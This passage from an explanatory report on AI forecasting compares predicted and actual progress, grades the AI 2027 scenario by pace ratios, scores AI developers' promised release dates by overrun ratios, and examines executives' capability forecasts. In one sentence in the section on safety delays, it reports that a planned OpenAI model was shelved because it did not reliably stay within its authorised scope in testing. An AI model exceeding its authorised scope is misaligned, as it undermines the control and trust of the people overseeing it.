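Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. The table slightly exaggerates how much they underestimated it, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low by October but can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may yet prove too high. He and most of the panel also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Still, if a score nearly reaches its 2030 forecast in 2026, that forecast was much too low, regardless of how the examples were chosen.

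He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps. When a model is weak, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds the same number of points each year will underestimate later scores.

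In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

### How the pace ratio of *AI 2027* works

One well-known forecast has erred in the opposite direction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far beyond any human, by the end of that year. (Alexander also graded the 2016 survey.) Because the story contains many numbers, its authors could later check how far actual progress had kept pace with it.

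They express the answer as a **pace ratio**, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario assumed. OpenAI's valuation makes a simple example. It stood at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after two months. OpenAI's valuation was at that level in October, after six:

2 months ÷ 6 months ≈ 0.33

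The scenario's other predictions varied in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue was forecast to be $18 billion by the end of 2025, and it was about $20 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was for the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, with a range of 58 to 66% depending on how the grades are combined. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. However, AI Futures Project had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now thinks the lead is two months at most.

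To turn a pace ratio into a date, divide the scenario's remaining time by it, counting from the day of publication. A pace of 0.65 stretches the interval by 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5. For full coding automation at the start of 2027:

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.65 ≈ 2027.9

This is December 2027, counting from the day of publication. Applying the ratio at the end of 2025, to only the one year then left until 2027, would give July 2027, which is five months too early because it ignores the delay that had already built up.

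The choice of ratio makes a considerable difference:

| Pace ratio | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 0.90 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 |

All of these dates assume a constant pace. The AI Futures Project expected the pace to slow because computing power and the number of researchers would grow more slowly. Adjusting its model for this moved the last row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The resolved predictions also come from the early part of the story, before AI begins to speed up its own development. The pace ratios from 2025 therefore do not test that speed-up, which the leap to superintelligence within a year depends on.

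### What the authors expected themselves

In a note added to AI 2027 in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median differ because AI can arrive only a little sooner than 2027 but could arrive decades later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 60% likely that AI will arrive after 2027.

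Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, which the scenario placed in March 2027. His median implied progress at about 0.4 times the scenario's pace. Progress at 0.65 times that pace is slower than the scenario but faster than his median implied. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the timeline forecast behind the scenario, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

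These forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier after coding tools improved faster than they expected. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. By August his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three dates assume that nothing but technical difficulty slows AI down.

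### The limits of self-grading

The AI Futures Project publishes its grades in a spreadsheet, which most forecasters don't do. But its forecasters decide how to score their own predictions, and several of their choices change the result.

The most important choice is how to average the grades. The 65% figure comes from averaging them within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combining the categories. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors trust these higher figures less because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which they consider a weaker guide to AI's abilities. That reason is sensible, and it shows they didn't just pick the most flattering number. But someone who disagreed about compute could use the same data to get a coding automation date seven months earlier.

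One prediction concerns the length of task that AI can complete, which METR measures by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is unclear what the forecast for this was. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they published, which contained an error.

The lowest grade, 17%, is for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The authors wrote their scenario before METR's trial found that AI had slowed experienced developers down, and they later decided that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. The grade comes from comparing a newer, lower estimate with the original. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, that the low figure mostly reflects this revision of the level rather than the rate of progress. The AI Futures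 Project says that the revision arguably makes the scenario's grade unfairly harsh.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% for their own calculations. AI progress may have sped up since the previous grading, but the two results are not directly comparable because the AI Futures Project also changed what it counted. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one on SWE-bench, where progress had been very slow, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say their largest error was overestimating public attention to AI, as the AI Digest forecasters also did. They acknowledge that China had not consolidated its AI companies by mid-2026, although it had in the scenario.

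Other self-graded records have the same problem. Since 2018, the State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions for the following year. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. It is also hard to detect a bias from a record like this. If most of the predictions were that something would happen within twelve months, they could fail only by being too early, and the record leaves out anything the report failed to predict.

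### Which corrections would have helped

Suppose someone had treated the AI Digest forecasts like software schedules and lengthened them by 1.3, the lower end of the average overrun in the software surveys. Progress that the forecasters expected in one year would then take 1.3 years. If scores rise steadily, only 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, of the expected gain arrives by the end of the year:

| Question | Median forecast | After lengthening by 1.3 | Actual |
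|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 84% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 56% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 52% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 36% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue | $16 billion | $13.4 billion | $30.4 billion |

The correction improves the SWE-bench forecast and makes the other five worse. It would also have worsened all nine forecasts from the 2022 survey that Alexander could score, the four AI forecasts in the persuasion tournament, and the panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro and revenue. The 2016 survey is the main exception among the expert forecasts, because its dates had no clear bias to correct.

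The same correction would have helped *AI 2027*. A pace of 75% corresponds to an overrun ratio of 1.33, almost exactly the software figure. The match is probably a coincidence, since *AI 2027* describes the progress of a whole field, not the schedule of a project. The pace also varied widely across the scenario's predictions. By Todd's figures, the scenario's largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Moving the scenario's revenue forecasts later would have made them less accurate too.

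Raising every forecast to correct for earlier underestimates is no safer as a general rule. Doing so with the AI Digest forecasts would have improved those for Cybench and revenue, but worsened the one for SWE-bench and made two nearly perfect forecasts less accurate. Forecasters could have made more use of the recent record of the quantity they were forecasting. Several of those who were too low on Cybench had not extended its trend, and Todd went wrong partly by giving too much weight to the slower years before 2024. Extending a recent trend is also an outside view, with the last year or two of AI progress as its reference class instead of other people's late projects. This method has limits too. A forecast that revenue would triple again in 2025 would have been well short, and a benchmark trend has to flatten as scores approach 100%.

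Better benchmark forecasts would not necessarily improve predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Digest forecasters correctly predicted that AI would pass human experts on RE-Bench in 2025. But Epoch AI warns that a high score on RE-Bench doesn't mean AI can take over AI research, because the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once.

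## Release dates that AI developers set for their own products

A developer that announces a release date is forecasting its own work, which is the kind of forecast the planning fallacy is about. In the twelve cases below, developers mostly kept promises made a few weeks before a release but missed every promise made three months or more ahead. The cases come from public statements and press reports, so they are not a fair sample of all the dates that developers set.

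### How to score a promised date

Anyone can make a company look punctual or late by choosing which of its statements to count after the outcomes are known, so the rule for choosing them has to be set beforehand. The record for each promise should include the date of the statement, the promised date, exactly what the developer promised, and the date it delivered. These dates give the overrun ratio, again measured from the date of the statement.

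Some details also need settling in advance:

- A period ends on its last day, so "by the end of 2025" means 31 December and "two to three weeks" means three. This favours the developer.
- The first clear public date for a product counts. A later date gets its own entry and doesn't replace the first.
- A product counts as delivered when the people it was meant for can use it in the form the developer described.
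- If the product is still missing, the case is open, and the count runs to a day on which it was known to be missing.
- "Soon" and "in the coming weeks" get no score.

| Promise | Stated | Promised by | Delivered | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI publishes the files of its model Grok-1 | 11 Mar 2024 | 18 Mar 2024 | 17 Mar 2024 | 6 ÷ 7 = 0.9 |
| OpenAI releases o3 | 4 Apr 2025 | 18 Apr 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 12 ÷ 14 = 0.9 |
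| xAI releases a coding model | 9 Jul 2025 | 31 Aug 2025 | 28 Aug 2025 | 50 ÷ 53 = 0.9 |
| A Tesla drives itself from the factory to its buyer | June 2025 | 28 Jun 2025 | 27 Jun 2025 | Below 1.0 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5 | 4 Apr 2025 | 4 Jul 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 125 ÷ 91 = 1.4 |
| xAI releases Grok 4.6 | 28 Jul 2026 | 7 Aug 2026 | 12 Aug 2026 | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 |
| Apple releases a more personal Siri | 10 Jun 2024 | 10 Jun 2025 | Not by end of 2025 | At least 1.5 |
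| xAI releases Grok 4.5 | 25 May 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 8 Jul 2026 | 44 ÷ 21 = 2.1 |
| Tesla runs an unsupervised taxi service in Austin | Jan 2025 | June 2025 | Jan 2026 | 12 ÷ 5 months = 2.4 |
| xAI publishes the files of Grok 3 | 24 Aug 2025 | 24 Feb 2026 | Open | At least 2.4 |
| xAI releases Grok 5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | Open | At least 3.1 |
| Tesla has a fully autonomous car | Oct 2015 | Oct 2018 | Not by end of 2025 | At least 3.4 |

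Six of these promises were for dates less than two months away. Developers kept four of them and missed the other two by 5 and 23 days. The other six were for dates at least three months away, and developers kept none of them. This may be partly because a developer who names a date two weeks away has usually finished most of the work. The longer-range promises also included the hardest products, so readers can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the longer lead time and how much to the difficulty of the product.

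Nine of the twelve promises come from the carmaker Tesla and the AI company xAI, both run by Elon Musk. xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026 and has since been renamed SpaceXAI and then SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk announces far more dates than most company heads, so his record is unusually easy to score but a poor guide to anyone else's.

### Grok 5

On 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI launched GPT-5, Musk wrote on X that Grok 5 would be out before the end of the year and would be "crushingly good" (TipRanks). Kanchwala (2025), in *Elon Musk Claims Grok 4 Better Than ChatGPT-5*, noted that xAI had released Grok 4 only a month earlier, so the new date suggested a major version roughly every six months.

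That November, Musk told an investment conference that Grok 5 was in training and would launch in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. The Swedish news site Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, published when Grok 4 was almost a year old, gives the target as the first three months of 2026. It reports that Grok 5 had been delayed several times and that nobody outside the company knew when it would launch. *Grok's Roadmap*, on the merchant Basenor's blog, says that Grok 5 also missed a second-quarter date and that the target became the end of 2026, but this is a weak source.

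On 10 November 2026 Musk predicted that Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5", a model from its competitor Anthropic, within "2 or 3 months", as reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). This isn't quite a release date, but it does put Grok 5 in the future. Counting from the first promise to that day:

Promised: 7 August to 31 December 2025 = 146 days  
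Elapsed: 7 August 2025 to 10 November 2026 = 460 days  
Overrun ratio: at least 460 ÷ 146 ≈ 3.1

In late November 2026 xAI's newest generally released model was Grok 4.7, so the ratio was still rising. If Grok 5 comes out two to three months after Musk's latest statement, the final ratio will be between 3.6 and 3.8.

The ratio for the November 2025 promise is lower, about 2.6, because the promise was made later and the target moved by only three months. Grok 5 isn't late by the latest statement. Someone who tracked only the newest target would nearly always have seen Grok 5 as a few months away and hardly ever as overdue.

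An outside view in August 2025 would have given a better release date, but one still much too early. Applying the average overrun of 22% that Jenkins and colleagues found for software schedules would have moved the date to 1 February 2026. Doubling the schedule, in line with the average at the company Little studied, would have moved it to late May.

xAI's own record was even less help. Grok-2 came 291 days after the first Grok, Grok 3 came 181 days after that, and Grok 4 another 142 days later. The average gap of 205 days would have put Grok 5 at the end of January 2026, and the trend toward shorter gaps would have put it even earlier. By 10 November 2026 the gap was already 489 days. Three past releases were too few to reveal how long a gap could get, and xAI meant Grok 5 to be a much bigger step, with 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Grok 4's 3 trillion.

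While Grok 5 was delayed, xAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between July and September 2026. Musk said that Grok 4.7 was roughly as capable as Anthropic's Opus 5. He now says Grok 5 should beat a model that didn't exist when he first promised Grok 5, so the product eventually released under that name may be quite different from the one he had in mind in 2025.

### The smaller Grok releases

In late July 2026, Musk said Grok 4.6 would launch around 7 August, according to *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (Mullick, 2026). It came out on 12 August, according to *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A five-day delay is trivial for almost any purpose, but the overrun ratio is 1.5, higher than for GPT-5, which was over a month late. Ratios for very short promises are unstable, so it's better to read them together with the number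 of days of delay.

Musk also said that Grok 4.7 would follow weeks later. It came out on 21 September, almost six weeks after Grok 4.6. The promise is too vague to score because "weeks" could mean two or ten.

Musk's accuracy about Grok 4.5 depends heavily on which of his statements is counted. xAI released the model on 8 July 2026, 23 days after the end of the range he first gave and one day before the last date he gave. On 25 May, he said that the model had finished its main training and was two to three weeks from release, according to Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported that SpaceX and Tesla staff were testing it privately on 28 June. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) then gave his public launch date as 9 July.

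In the June statement, Musk also promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. xAI released a new model each month from July to September, but none in October. It isn't clear that xAI trained all three from scratch.

Whether Musk's forecast for Grok 4.8 was accurate depends on what he meant by "training". In mid-September he said that the model would finish training that week, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Eight weeks later he announced that "training (aka pre-training)" was done and that the model had moved on to reinforcement learning, a later stage that improves it with feedback. The September forecast may have been right if he meant only pretraining, but if he meant all of the training, it was off by more than seven weeks and the work was still going on.

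Musk attributed the delay to two things. The team had rewritten the software for reinforcement learning and for running the model, which "took some extra time", and the data for another stage needed a lot of cleaning, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*.

Technical difficulty can't explain every delay. In August 2025 Musk said that xAI would publish the files of Grok 3 within about six months, so that anyone could run it, according to The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025). xAI had apparently not done so by November 2026, although Grok 3 was already finished when Musk spoke and the company had published Grok-1 within six days of saying it would. Most likely xAI changed its priorities, which nobody could have predicted by estimating the work involved.

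### Tesla's self-driving promises

Musk has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas since 2013, and they form the longest series of this kind. The table tracks each promise only to the end of 2025, when Tesla still sold its system as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and the driver had to watch the road.

| Stated | Promise | Time allowed | Time elapsed by end of 2025 | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
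| Oct 2014 | People can sleep in the car by 2023 | 9.2 years | 11.2 years | At least 1.2 |
| Oct 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | 3 years | 10.2 years | At least 3.4 |
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | 2 years | 10 years | At least 5.0 |
| May 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel in about two years | 2 years | 8.6 years | At least 4.3 |
| Jul 2020 | Basic functions for driving anywhere unaided, this year | 6 months | 5.5 years | At least 11 |
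| Jul 2023 | Full self-driving later this year | 6 months | 2.5 years | At least 5 |

All six promises are about roughly the same product, but the ratios run from 1.2 to 11. The 2014 promise has the lowest ratio because it allowed nine years. It isn't in the main table because it didn't clearly refer to Tesla's own cars. Averaging the ratios would be a mistake because the promises are repeated estimates of one project.

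In every year from 2018 to 2025, Musk said that some form of full autonomy would arrive that year or the next, so his predicted dates kept moving later. The dates in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers instead moved earlier over time. "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time," Musk said in July 2023, while predicting that the system would be better than a human driver by December.

Several of Musk's narrower promises came true. In January 2025 he said Tesla would launch unsupervised self-driving as a paid service in Austin, Texas, that June. The service opened on 22 June, but only to invited customers, in a limited area and at limited times, and with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. Five days later, a Tesla drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer with nobody inside, a day earlier than Musk had promised.

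In April 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. In July 2025 he expected autonomous ride-hailing to reach about half of the US population by the end of that year. Tesla began giving some rides in Austin without an employee on board in January 2026, but by late 2026 its driverless service was still small compared with those forecasts.

Some of these promises depended on approval from regulators, as Musk often said. Waiting for approval could excuse a delay in opening a service in a particular state, but it wasn't why drivers still had to supervise the system.

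### OpenAI, Apple and Meta

For much of the second half of 2024, OpenAI was developing a model called Orion that it intended to release as GPT-5, according to The Information. Orion didn't improve enough on earlier models, so OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Orion could be counted either as the planned product released under a lesser name or as a failed project that a different one replaced. OpenAI hadn't announced a date for Orion, so Orion gets no score under the rule.

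OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the first usable forecast on 4 April 2025, when he wrote on X that o3 would come in a couple of weeks and GPT-5 "in a few months". OpenAI released o3 twelve days later and GPT-5 on 7 August. If "a few" means three, GPT-5 took 1.4 times as long as forecast, and if it means four, GPT-5 was three days late.

On 10 June 2024, Apple announced a version of its assistant Siri that could use personal information and act inside apps. It was one of a set of AI features due over the next year. In March 2025, Apple acknowledged that the new Siri was taking longer than it had expected. Apple still had not released it at the end of 2025, so the ratio of actual to planned time is at least 1.5. The case is a useful addition because Apple has a reputation for careful announcements and had already advertised the feature.

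Meta had an internal target of mid-March 2026 for a model codenamed Avocado, and the press reported a delay. Meta released a model called Muse Spark on 8 April. If this was Avocado, it was a little over three weeks late. Because Meta never announced the March target, there is no announcement date from which to calculate the ratio of actual to planned time. Access for outside developers would need a separate entry, because a company can put a model into its own apps well before letting others build on it.

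### Delays chosen for safety

So far, this section has counted delays the same way regardless of cause. But in a few of the 2026 delays, the team finished on time and then held the model back for testing, so it had not underestimated the work.

OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 after the US government asked for additional testing on national security grounds, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5 Ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Debut*. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic moved a planned pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027. Starting late can make the model late even if every later stage takes as long as planned.

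In these cases, it helps to record both the day the model worked and the day the public got it. Suppose a developer promises a model in six months, has it working on schedule, and then tests it for two more months. The ratio of actual to promised time is 1.0 for readiness and 8 ÷ 6 = 1.3 for release. A customer needs the release figure, but someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do something needs the readiness figure, because the ability exists inside the company before release.

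In practice, the two kinds of delay are hard to separate. GPT-6.1 Astra was ready in the sense that OpenAI could run and test it. But a usable product also has to stay within its authorised scope, so one could equally say that OpenAI had underestimated how long it would take to build a model that does.

Companies also have several reasons for a delay and can choose which to emphasise. When Altman postponed GPT-5, he said that OpenAI could make it much better than planned, that combining its parts had proved harder than expected, and that the company wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. Adnkronos' *Elon Musk* describes a staff memo which explained that Grok 4.5 was late because the companies wanted to make it more efficient. That could be a deliberate improvement, or it could mean that the first version was too expensive to run. Outsiders rarely have the evidence to tell, and a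 company looks better if it attributes a delay to care than if it admits that the product doesn't work yet.

If safety delays become more common, forecasts based on records of old software projects will underestimate how late AI releases are, because government testing delayed few of the payroll systems and websites in those records.

### How the scoring changes the result

Several of the ratios depend on choices that reasonable people could make differently:

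| Case | Main scoring | Alternative | Result of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 2.1 | Use the last announced date | One day early |
| Grok 5 | At least 3.1 | Use the November 2025 promise | At least 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | Read "a few months" as four | 1.0 |
| Tesla in Austin | 2.4 | Accept the service with a safety monitor | 0.9 |

These choices also affect the median ratio for the twelve promises, which is at least 1.5. Leaving out the four products that were still undelivered when the count ended lowers it to 1.2. Also counting the Austin service as delivered, despite its safety monitor, lowers it to just under 1, which makes the developers appear to typically deliver on time.

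Leaving out unreleased products is the less defensible of these two choices and the easier mistake to make, because lists of releases don't include them.

### Data-centre schedules

Large models need large data centres, so construction delays can hold up a model even if its developers finish their own work on time. In November 2026 Musk warned that getting so much computing power "turned on, cooled and working reliably is incredibly hard". He thought that even a few months of accumulated delays across the industry would leave companies needing hundreds of billions of dollars more in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Data Centre Delays Could Leave AI Firms Short* (2026) notes that he published no calculations and has a commercial interest. SpaceX rents out computing capacity, and a shortage of money would hurt its smaller rivals. But the International Energy Agency has also named strained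 electricity networks, long queues for grid connections and a shortage of electrical equipment as obstacles.

The data-centre operator Iren had planned to have capacity worth more than $4 billion a year in contracted revenue running by the end of 2026. It now expects to reach that level in January 2027, or possibly by the end of February, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Says 2027 AI Cash Crunch Will Be ‘Nuts’* (2026). Iren had the money, but a customer changed the design and suppliers had their own schedules. This fits Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's account of construction overruns, in which clients change what they want, better than it fits a simple failure of planning.

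According to *Elon Musk* (Booth, 2025), xAI took 122 days in 2024 to turn an abandoned factory in Memphis into Colossus, then the world's largest supercomputer. Booth gives no planned date, so this doesn't show whether xAI finished on schedule. But xAI has spent more than a year failing to release Grok 5, so building a data centre quickly doesn't guarantee releasing a model quickly.

Several promises about data centres can soon be checked. Anthropic expects that in December 2026 it will receive all the computing capacity it has ordered from SpaceX. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September 2026, and Musk said he would be surprised if it had less than 13 gigawatts at the end of 2027.

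### Why lists of missed deadlines mislead

Missed deadlines are more newsworthy than kept ones, so news coverage can make developers seem late more often than they are. Suppose developers promise 120 release dates and miss 40, and journalists report 80% of the missed dates but only 20% of the kept ones. A reader would find 32 late products and 16 punctual ones, and conclude that developers miss two-thirds of their dates instead of one-third. Developers missed eight of the twelve dates in the main table, which is also two-thirds, so the true rate could be only one-third if coverage were this skewed.

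Secrecy can distort the public record of missed release dates. Most schedules are internal, so if a company slips by six months before announcing anything, the public doesn't see the delay. A company that announces each model on the day of release never sets a public date that it could miss. The schedules that do become public come disproportionately from people who like to announce things early and from projects late enough for someone to leak the plan.

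Nobody appears to have published a systematic dataset comparing promised and actual release dates for AI models. The public evidence on whether AI data centres open on time is also mostly individual cases.

Even a complete dataset wouldn't show whether developers expected to meet the dates they announced. A manager may set a date the team has only a one-in-five chance of meeting, because people work harder with a close deadline. Musk's announcement of Grok 5 on the day of a rival's launch looks at least partly like marketing. When investors sued Tesla over its self-driving timelines, the company's lawyers successfully argued that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism that nobody should rely on. A high overrun ratio for dates like these doesn't prove that the developer's private estimates are bad.

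If a company's announced dates are regularly too early, an outsider who has only the public date can reasonably expect the next one to be too early as well, whether the cause is optimism, motivation or salesmanship. It is harder to know by how much. Multiplying Musk's latest estimate of "2 or 3 months" for Grok 5 by that model's own ratio of 3.1 gives a date between May and August 2027, while using the ratio of 1.5 for Grok 4.6 gives February or March.

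## Capability dates announced by the heads of AI companies

Heads of AI companies also predict when AI will be able to do certain things. These are capability forecasts even if the company hopes to build the AI itself. Because company heads are partly forecasting their own work, the planning fallacy may affect them more than it affects outside researchers.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Stated confidence | Status in early December 2026 |
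|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | "I think" | Missed |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" | Window still open |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | 28 October 2025 | September 2026 | "Plausible" | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | 28 October 2025 | March 2028 | "Goal" | Not yet due |
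| Elon Musk: AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2024 | End of 2025, or April 2026 | "Probably" | Missed |

### AI writing 90% of code

In March 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The first forecast has a deadline, but Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. The second can't be scored because he said only that it "may" happen.

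If he meant everyone's code, he was far off. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions. They estimated that AI wrote 30% of the functions that American developers published on the code-sharing site GitHub in December 2024, and 24% of those by German developers. Reaching 90% by September 2025 would have meant tripling the American share in nine months. After the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20 to 25% of the code that companies put into use, though a chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence.

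A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant Anthropic's code. A little over seven months after the forecast, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company's share would be closer to 90% if it included all the scripts that were used once and discarded, but people don't usually count those. Greenblatt relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, so outsiders can't fully check his estimate.

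Amodei described the result more favourably. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, a range only the top of which would fulfil his prediction. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Headlines such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* omit this qualification.

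Individual engineers made even larger claims. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code himself for more than two months. Across the company, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic would presumably have announced it if the share had passed 90%. By then, 14 months had passed since Amodei's prediction, which allowed at most six, so the overrun ratio is probably at least 14 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.3. Greenblatt's guess that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months may also prove too early.

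Still, Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. A forecast of 10% for that autumn would have been 40 points too low, and Amodei's was too high by about as much. One miss also proves little about his judgement. Greenblatt interprets the forecast as leaving a 35% chance of failure within six months. He thinks he would have beaten Amodei by "a little over 1 bit", meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did.

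### Why the share of code is a poor measure

Even if AI writes 90% of code, that share doesn't measure how much work it saves. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day by hand and has AI write another 900 lines of charts and small tools she would otherwise have done without. AI now writes 90% of her code, but she still writes 100 lines by hand, and her useful output may have grown only slightly.

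Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes 40% of her time and AI cuts that time to zero, she works 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt guessed that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive. One of his readers expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that engineers at good companies check the quality of what they merge.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If AI wrote exactly 80% of that code, the remaining 20% was 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. AI could therefore have reached its 80% share without replacing any of the code that people used to write.

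Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The developers in METR's 2025 trial also overestimated how much AI helped them.

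### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic was the only AI company that Greenblatt knew of with an official date for AGI, but it has expressed its forecast with varying confidence. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* compares the versions. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In its March 2025 policy recommendations to the White House, Anthropic anticipated that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its blog post about the recommendations, it wrote more confidently that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

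That same month, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or maybe four years. Four years would be March 2029, so this is a much weaker claim about early 2027 than the one in the blog post. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance by early 2027.

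Anthropic defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The company that trained it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Greenblatt turned the description into abilities that someone could check. Powerful AI would be able to do all or nearly all of the following:

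- AI research and development, with progress at least as fast as it would be with human researchers.
- The remote work of any given company or laboratory in most scientific fields.
- The great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. In late 2025 he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

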